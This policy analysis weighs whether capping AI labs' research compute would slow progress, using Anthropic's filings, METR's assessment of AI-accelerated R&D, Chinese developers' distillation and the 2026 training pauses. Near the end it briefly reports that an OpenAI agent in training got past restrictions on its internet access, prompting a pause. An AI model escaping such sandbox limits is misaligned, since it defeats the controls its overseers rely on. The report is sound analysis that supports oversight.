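If all of the 66% was capabilities research, and Anthropic had cut that to 15% of its compute in the first half of 2026, it would have freed about $4.6 billion of compute. Moving all of it to paying customers would have almost tripled the compute serving them.

Anthropic says customers want more compute than it can supply, so it could probably sell some of this. It doesn't say how much more they want at current prices, and it might have to cut prices steeply to sell three times as much. Some chips may also be poorly suited to customers. In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't fit its needs if they change.

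Gan also argues that if Anthropic turns customers away while keeping most of its compute for other uses, it must value research compute above the revenue those chips would earn. Selling the chips' output would therefore not fully compensate the company for a cap. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* supports this reading. He describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve it. He also concludes that Anthropic will do nothing on its own to pace its development beyond admitting outside evaluators.

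Epoch AI notes that an AI company may not control the chips that serve its customers through a cloud partner, and so may be unable to turn them to research. This is an advantage for pacing, because compute moved there would be harder to take back if the company abandoned its cap. But an AI company can also rent more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, leaving the rest to others. Gan takes a company's stock of chips as given, but Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute suggests that a company can add to it fairly quickly.

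### Measuring better methods

Research compute improves models partly through larger training runs and partly through better methods. Researchers usually measure the improvement in methods by comparing how much training compute models from different years needed to perform equally well on a test.

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, such as the threefold and tenfold figures that Cunningham and colleagues list, differ partly because they measure different things. Some researchers look only at how well a model predicts text after pretraining, which misses improvements in reinforcement learning. Others use benchmark scores, which capture those improvements but also rise when a company trains on material that resembles the test. Researchers can count better data as a better method or as a separate input. A model that learned from a stronger one, such as DeepSeek-V3, looks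 more efficient than it is if researchers don't count the stronger model's compute.

The answer also depends on the size of the models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began with an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, which together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10, so the total gain was below 100-fold.

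Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM is an older network design that reads text one word at a time, and the transformer replaced it. The transformer's advantage grew with training compute. When they extrapolated this trend to the largest models, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the change to transformers. At small scale, methods had improved far more slowly than people thought.

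### If methods need scale

This finding strengthens the case for a compute cap, because a company with less compute gets less out of the methods it already has and may overlook new ones whose benefits don't appear in small tests.

The first effect need not be large. If a new method's advantage over an old one grows with the fifth root of training compute, a company that cuts its training run to a quarter of its size also loses about a quarter of that advantage. The combined loss is 5.3-fold, compared with fourfold from the smaller run alone and sixteenfold in Cunningham and colleagues' extreme case. A capped company that kept its final runs at full size would avoid this effect for a while.

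The second effect seems more important, because most research compute goes to experiments. But the evidence for it comes mainly from one design change, the move to the transformer around 2017. Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the other innovations they tested depended little on scale, and their figure for the largest models is an extrapolation. The next important method may depend on scale as the transformer did, or it may work well in a small test. The history gives a reason to expect that a cap would slow the search for methods, but not an estimate of how much.

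### Cheaper models on the same chips

The price of a given level of performance has fallen very quickly, which seems to weaken the case for a cap. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Epoch AI finds that this price has dropped about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, because of a lower price and greater efficiency, with no loss of margin.

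If research agents became cheaper to run at Epoch's rate, a company cut from 64% to 15% could be running as many agents of the same ability as before the cut in under seven months. The earlier calculation, which assumed that efficiency tripled every year, gave about 16 months.

Seven months is too pessimistic an estimate for the cap. Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete, and neither change lets a company do more with the chips it has. More importantly, Epoch tracks the cost of matching a level of performance that some model has already reached. A company trying to advance the frontier wants its agents to be as capable as possible, so it may use the savings to run better agents instead of more of them.

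These savings also came while companies were spending far more on research compute, so they don't show that methods would improve without that compute. For example, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI found a way to make a better model with a smaller final run, but it may have needed all the experiments that money paid for. This is a strong argument against limiting only the size of training runs, but a weak one against limiting research compute as a whole.

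### Everything grew at once

Compute's contribution is hard to isolate because success brings a company other advantages along with more compute. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes how OpenAI's and Anthropic's early successes attracted investment, customers and talented staff. The money buys chips, the staff find better methods, and the resulting models attract more investment, customers and staff.

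A made-up example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a company's records show that its training compute grows fourfold a year and its models gain 11 points a year on some test. Those records fit two accounts equally well. If ten times the compute is worth 10 points, the extra compute explains 6 of the 11 points and better methods explain the other 5, which is as much as about three times the compute would have added. If ten times the compute is worth only 5 points, better methods explain 8 of the 11 points, which is as much as a fortyfold increase in compute would have added.

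Researchers can narrow the range by comparing large and small models from the same year, which use similar methods. But if the value of a method depends on scale, a comparison among small models gives the wrong answer for large ones. The effect of staff is even harder to separate out, as Whitfill and Wu found when they tried to measure whether researchers can replace chips. Spending on research compute rises from one period to the next in all the public figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, so using them to predict the effect of a cut requires assuming that research slows down with fewer chips in the same way as it sped up with more.

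## Assessments inside laboratories: how far AI already speeds up AI research

Spending records show how much compute a company buys, but not how much of its progress comes from AI helping with the research. Estimating that requires data companies normally keep to themselves. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR see a good deal of this data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

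### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on inference for AI agents, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

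METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions. It has criticised Anthropic before, finding in May that the company had not adequately supported its case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research (METR, 2026).

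The unreleased models turned out to be important. Three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR did not ask to try them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from Anthropic's scores and dated a model the company never released by when most employees could first use it. Anthropic's researchers already have these models, but anyone who follows only public releases sees them late or never.

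### The twofold figure

METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No outsider seems to have a clear account of how it differs from Epoch's own. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale.

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

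The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Results also depend on the difficulty rating the index uses for each task. If a new model solves many more tasks than the last one, it may have improved a lot, or it may have reached a level where many tasks have similar difficulty. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

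A factor of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. But METR's overall judgement rests on more than the index. Most of the team concluded, partly from evidence they could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, though some members disagreed. The majority would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz notes that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. There is a good case that Anthropic has sped up, but a weaker one that its pace has doubled.

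### Why METR rules out training compute

METR says it is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training runs did not cause the steeper trend. Bigger training runs make better models, but training compute was already growing before October 2025, and that growth is part of the old trend. Compute could explain the steeper trend only if it had started growing faster. METR had the company's figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and they did not support that explanation.

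If this is right, the other causes of progress have strengthened by much more than a factor of two. Suppose larger training runs supplied 7.5 of the old 15 points a year and still supply 7.5. Everything else would then have gone from 7.5 points a year to 21.5, almost a threefold increase. The even split is only an illustration, since Anthropic redacted the real division of progress among compute, data and algorithms, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*.

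Extra chips may explain part of the acceleration. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but its summary treats the compute used for experiments separately. Research agents also need chips. By the lower bounds in Anthropic's accounts, its compute spending on R&D and internal use rose about fivefold, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Dean Ball has remarked that frontier companies have enormously expanded their inference compute. When an agent speeds up a researcher, the speedup can correctly be credited to either the AI or the chips it runs on.

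### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. It calls this figure subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff have no consensus on it. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

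The 80% is a share of the *increase*, which makes it easy to misread. Of the extra 14 points a year, about 11 would come from AI. Without them Anthropic would still be gaining about 18 points a year, which is 1.2 times its old rate. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI accounted for only half of the increase, the figure would be 1.3. (Both are slightly too low, because AI was already helping a little before October 2025.)

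Staff report far larger effects. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR rightly treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a researcher who finishes a script in an hour may still wait two days for a chip or a result.

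A randomised trial in early 2025 gives another reason to distrust such polls. METR had 16 experienced developers bring 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it made them 19% slower, as Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* recounts. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026, but the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is harder to dismiss.

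When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, developers increasingly avoided the study, or kept tasks out of it, because they didn't want to do the work without AI. METR (2026) therefore thinks its newer estimate of AI's benefit is probably too low and misses the most active AI users in particular. Trials of this kind can no longer measure the benefit well, and self-reports are likely to exaggerate it.

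Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nonetheless argues that it implies a more than twofold gain for researchers, if each line is as good and as concise as before. A rough calculation in the growth model with σ at 1 shows how this can work. If coding has a weight of one third in research labour and all other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice, the output, while a weight of one half gives 2.8 times. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The assumption about quality is a big one, since agents may write longer code for the same job and also write code that nobody would have bothered with before.

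Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what Anthropic's earlier figure of a fourfold productivity gain for its staff would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and instead having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, every hour. The author finds that very unlikely. METR's estimate for the whole company is easier to believe, and it is the relevant one for a cap.

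### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. METR could respond only by disclosing that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they do. Anthropic removed the breakdown of progress by cause, estimates of how much parts of training had sped up, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

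Readers can check the general reasoning about the index, but not whether training compute kept to its old trend or how METR arrived at 80%. If other experts had seen the evidence, they could have tried to resolve these questions, though they might not have settled them. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

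Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to hide which methods worked, but a weaker one for hiding totals, such as the share of progress that came from algorithms. Rivals might still use even a total to decide where to invest. McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own, and he promises a report within weeks with Anthropic's analysis of its speed.

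### The companies' own measurements

Anthropic's earlier public estimate was lower than METR's. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speedup from AI but put it below twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was only slightly under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

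Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold by 15 July, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

The estimates kept rising through the autumn. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. A regulator relying on released models would have had the lower estimate of about 1.7.

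Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a serious weakness. A 26% share could also go with almost any effect on speed, because if Claude leads the easiest work, the rest may still be limited by how fast people work. METR's interviewees said that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though they saw "signs of life". This kind of assistance is still weak recursion in Ball's sense, and it apparently came close to doubling Anthropic's pace.

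OpenAI has published results from testing 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. It measured log-perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

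The sevenfold figure isn't comparable with METR's twofold one, because nobody knows how many points on a capability index a given fall in log-perplexity corresponds to. Larger training runs also lower log-perplexity, so the curve alone isn't enough to establish that better methods caused the fall, let alone that AI found them. OpenAI may also have been catching up. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so a return to larger runs could have produced a steep fall after a flat stretch.

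In his essay questioning whether an intelligence explosion is under way, Ramez Naam cites other OpenAI data and reads the company's models' results on real research tasks as flat. This is a fair objection to claims that AI is about to do research alone, but a much weaker one to METR's finding, because a model that can't finish a research project may still save the person doing it several days.

### Did Anthropic only catch up?

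The best criticism of METR's interpretation comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. But that doubling came from OpenAI's models. The pace of Anthropic's models didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later than OpenAI's.

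The industry-wide figures fit this account. Epoch AI finds that the best score by any company has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, with no second acceleration. When METR included models from every developer in its own analysis, the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's older models scored below their real ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

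METR partly concedes the point, saying that causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025 and that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. But a late start with reinforcement learning should produce one change of pace and then a straight line, and METR cites evidence that some growth rates have recently risen again as a reason its estimate might be too low. OpenAI's curve also fits nostalgebraist's explanation poorly, because OpenAI had reasoning models in 2024 and the curve covers models before any reinforcement learning. Something else changed at OpenAI in early 2026, even if it was only the size of the runs.

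The objection therefore weakens the 80% figure more than the 1.9 figure. If half of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up, AI's present effect is closer to 1.3 than to 1.6.

Another possibility is that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview was a larger model than usual for its date, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to its trend. Mowshowitz grants that one could make that case from public models alone, but he thinks it fails once unreleased models are included, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. dprkay finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matches the data well. That would still be an acceleration, but smaller than METR's central estimate.

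### Easily checked tasks

Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a program can check, and companies can train on similar tasks. Epoch AI warns in its study of whether progress has accelerated that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR says it might have overestimated the acceleration for the same reason, and is unsure how far its finding extends to broader and less well-specified work. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. As a model approaches full marks, they can no longer measure its improvement, which could hide an acceleration.

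This limitation is serious for forecasts of AI's economic effects but matters less for the loop inside a company. Todd argues that skill at agentic coding is more important than mathematics for starting such a loop, and would therefore watch Anthropic's index most closely. METR adds that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world effects. But AI research also includes work that is hard to check, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, and an index of well-specified tasks can't show whether AI is getting better at that. If it isn't, human judgement could become the bottleneck and slow the loop even without a cap.

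### What a rule would have to count

If METR is right, the capabilities of Anthropic's models began to grow about twice as fast over the past year, while its training compute grew no faster than before. A regulator tracking only training runs would have missed the cause of this speedup, and limits on the size of those runs would have restrained only a different cause of progress. A cap on capabilities research therefore has to include the inference that runs the research agents, as Larsen and Dean's cap does.

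Limiting agents alone would not be enough either. By METR's figures, taking all AI help away from Anthropic's researchers would reduce progress from about 29 points a year to 18, or by a little under 40%. The 15% cap would slow research by about half if the compute elasticity is 0.5 and total compute stays fixed. Most of today's progress comes from people, experiments and larger training runs, so a company that lost its agents would still progress slightly faster than it did before it had them. This balance will shift if AI takes over more of the work.

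A company under the cap would presumably keep the uses of chips that helped it most and give up others. If agents provide a 1.6-fold speedup from a small share of the chips, Anthropic could keep running all its agents and cut less useful experiments, which would make the cap weaker than the elasticity suggests. If agents already use a large share, it would have to give up some of them. METR saw how Anthropic's spending on agents had changed over time, but the company redacted the detailed description of the data. Publishing just the share of chips that agents use would greatly help in designing a cap.

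Requiring a lab to wait before using a new model would limit its AI agents without anyone having to count the chips they run on. If the polls are even roughly right about the difference between models, staff got twice as much help from the October model as from one they had used a few months earlier, so a nine-month wait would deprive Anthropic of a good part of AI's help. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would reduce that help very little.

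METR also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times and it isn't confident. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a roughly twofold speedup from extra research labour rules out the strongest claims that labour is useless without more chips. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, especially if the best algorithms emerge only at larger scales.

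This counts against the proposal to move compute, since cutting experiments does less to slow researchers who can manage without extra experiments. But the evidence comes from a company whose spending on research and internal compute had risen about fivefold in a year. Anthropic could easily avoid a shortage of chips while its supply was growing that fast. METR's observations there don't test whether it could also avoid a shortage after losing three quarters of its research compute.

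METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. A cap would depend on that division, which Larsen and Dean want companies to publish every two weeks.

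## Experience with less compute: Chinese developers, training pauses and a safety pledge

METR studied a company whose supply of chips was growing fast. Three other cases come closer to showing what happens when a developer has to work with fewer chips. Chinese developers have worked for years with far less compute than American ones. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and in 2023 OpenAI promised safety research a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. None of these cases isolates the effect of having less compute, because other things changed at the same time.

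### Few chips, good models

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the US 77% of the total and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one. Comparisons between developers vary more. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese labs, even counting the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. Parrack puts one leading American lab at only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

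Export controls explain much of the gap. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the US and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, and since December 2024 the US has also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese companies therefore buy the American chips they legally can, smuggle others, and rent more in foreign data centres. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and fly home with the result.

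Yet ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are only about six or seven months behind American ones, and would add roughly two months because American companies keep their best models in-house for longer before release. The US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and found the gap widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap has held steady.

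These figures seem to weaken the case for a compute cap. If Chinese developers can come within seven months of the frontier with a sixteenth of the compute, American companies might not slow down much after losing three quarters of theirs. The usual answer is that Chinese developers are following the leaders, and a follower needs less compute than a leader.

### What a follower saves

Distillation, as the term is now loosely used, means training one model on answers collected from exchanges with another. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had counted more than 16 million such exchanges through 24,000 accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese companies. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that by September five companies had collected over 180 million messages in five months.

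Distillation saves compute because a follower can train on the solutions that a leader found through reinforcement learning, without repeating the failed attempts. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its strongest model. The follower also avoids using its own chips to generate the examples, as CNAS (2026) points out. Once one Chinese developer has trained on them, others can distil from that developer's model.

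Distillation has limits. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. Distilled models also perform worse than the original, especially when they are small. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics competition, while the largest model distilled from it scored 72.6% and the smallest 28.9%. Epoch AI also argues that a developer using distillation must still do much of its own reinforcement learning to get a model that can reason in many different settings.

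Chinese developers can follow American companies in other ways. They read published papers and learn from researchers who change companies or gossip. Datasets and training environments that American companies buy at a premium often sell for much less some months later. Spies can steal a company's methods or the model itself. Even knowing that something works is useful, because a developer can then spend heavily on reproducing it. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite having limited information about it.

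The Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk thinks the other channels reduce it a little more, and that China would therefore be 13 to 14 months behind if it didn't follow the US.

This estimate is weaker support for a cap than it looks. Only the gap of six or seven months is an observation. The institute derives the 13 months from how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, which assumes that compute still matters about as much as it did then. Anyone who doubts that assumption can instead explain the small gap by saying that Chinese researchers get more out of each chip.

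Epoch AI finds that explanation unlikely. Chinese companies have made real advances, especially in efficiency, but most of the largest advances in AI, including the transformer and the first reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute. American companies also pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for prices, and can copy any good idea that a Chinese company publishes. A more telling fact is that MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) still use most of their research compute for experiments. If followers didn't need experiments, these companies would presumably have cut them.

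A single good model is poor evidence of how much a shortage of compute matters. RAND notes that even American companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with fewer chips can concentrate them on a few models. It will then have less compute left for experiments, customers and a broad field of competing companies.

So the Chinese record does not show that redirecting compute would do little to slow AI progress. If every American company accepted the same cap, none of them would have a stronger model to learn from. A company that accepted a cap alone could follow its American rivals much as DeepSeek does, and would probably fall less far behind than its loss of chips suggests, but those rivals would keep advancing the frontier.

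The institute's estimate also implies a rough figure for the time lost to the cap. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if all four are worth the same amount of time, each is worth a little over three months. Cutting capabilities research from 64% of compute to 15% gives up just over two doublings, or about seven months. That is somewhat less than the nine months calculated earlier from Gan's equation for an 18-month takeoff.

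### When the chips run short

Taking chips away from developers who already had them would be a better test, and something like this began in autumn 2026. The US Commerce Department made it much harder for Chinese companies to use advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says that such remote access made up nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips another fifth. Tencent's president told analysts that the company would slow the training of its Hunyuan models and delay updates. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu also pushed back its releases, and predicts that China's lag in AI will grow to as much as nine months.

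This is the most direct evidence so far that a developer with fewer chips trains its models later. But American companies were cracking down on distillation at the same time. Anthropic says its new defences cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%, though it doesn't expect them to work indefinitely. If the gap does reach nine months, nobody will be able to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing Claude's answers. The largest Chinese companies also have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, so the full effect may take a while to appear.

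### Would China overtake a slower United States?

American AI developers currently lead Chinese ones by about seven months. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects that did not slow down would otherwise pull ahead. This reasoning is too simple because it assumes that China would keep its present speed whatever American companies did.

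The blogger scaling01 distinguishes two gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*: how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The second can be much longer. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the first gap at four to eight months. It also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted completely, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

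If the lead is six months, China would take twelve months to cover ground that American companies covered in six, which is half their old speed. With a compute elasticity of 0.5, the 15% cap would also slow American companies to about half their old speed until they added more chips, so the lead would hold roughly steady. In practice it would probably shrink, because capped companies, unlike halted ones, would still release new models for China to learn from.

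Nobody has ever watched the leader stop, so the year is a judgement and the calculation can be no better than that. Some people in the Chinese industry seem to agree with the reasoning behind it. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to get ahead. (Another report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.)

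China may be able to follow most closely in coding, the work that matters most for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, but a developer who uses Claude to write software still sees each file it edits and each test it runs. A Chinese company can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. ChinaTalk reports that about 13 million of the first 16 million exchanges came from a MiniMax campaign focused on this kind of coding.

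Moving compute to customers could make this worse. Anthropic's defences against distillation may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, and a company that suddenly had three times as much capacity to sell would be more tempted to relax such defences.

Parrack thinks the US has room to slow down because its main advantage is compute, not its few months' lead in research. Parrack estimates that an American lab with 3.5 times the compute of an equally capable Chinese lab is about 1.9 times as fast, so it could give up some speed and still stay ahead. This estimate implies a compute elasticity of about 0.5, the value Gan assumes.

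How much it could give up depends on the ratio. Suppose both labs start with 64% of their compute in capabilities research, and the Chinese lab changes nothing:

| American lab's research share | Its research compute compared with the Chinese lab's | Its research speed at equal capability |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 37% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 18% | equal | equal |
| 15% | 0.8 times | 0.9 times |

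On these figures, the 15% cap removes slightly more than the whole American advantage. If the true ratio is 16, the capped American lab still does research about twice as fast as the Chinese one. Parrack suggests, as one option, that the US could spend twice as much on research as China and let its lead grow. With a ratio of 3.5, that would mean a cap of about 37%, much looser than Larsen and Dean's.

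Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the US could not. If four equal Chinese developers combined their chips, they would have four units to the leading American lab's 3.5, and would be ahead even without a cap. The US as a whole would still have far more compute, but several competing companies currently divide it.

The argument weakens further if chip controls fail. By the end of 2027, about two thirds of China's AI compute will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours, so American policy has a large effect on the ratio. Chinese companies may also get round the new rules. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told Mint that middlemen might be able to lease capacity in places like Japan or Kazakhstan, and a large number of Nvidia's H200 chips are reportedly in Hong Kong. China also makes its own chips, though AI Futures Project's *Why America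 Wins* predicts that its leading manufacturer, SMIC, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. A one-year slowdown is therefore much safer in this respect than a five-year one.

Theft could erase the US lead however fast American companies move. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both argue that these companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so if they race to a very capable model, China might have it soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could leave the US with a larger lead when it matters, but a compute cap doesn't require companies to improve their security.

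There is also no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead the US needed to be and getting no clear answer. Qian finds most of China's other supposed advantages irrelevant to a short slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the US but can't turn it into research without chips. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers working in the US in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If the required lead is always a bit larger than the present one, no amount of evidence about China will make a slowdown acceptable.

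The evidence for a limited slowdown is stronger than the evidence for any particular cap. The AI Futures Project says the US can speed up again if China gets too close. That requires someone to measure the gap, including both sides' unreleased models, and to act before it closes.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily stopped some work, though for much shorter periods. Rodriguez says OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August.

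A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI then cancelled the release of its next model. Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

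Outsiders don't know how OpenAI used the chips in the meantime. When a company stops one kind of training, its researchers can use the hardware for smaller experiments or to generate data, and most of that would still count as capabilities research under Larsen and Dean's definition. The August pause may therefore have changed the order of OpenAI's work more than the amount. The September pause was closer to a limit on which models may do research, because it covered agents using the most capable models but apparently left staff free to use weaker ones.

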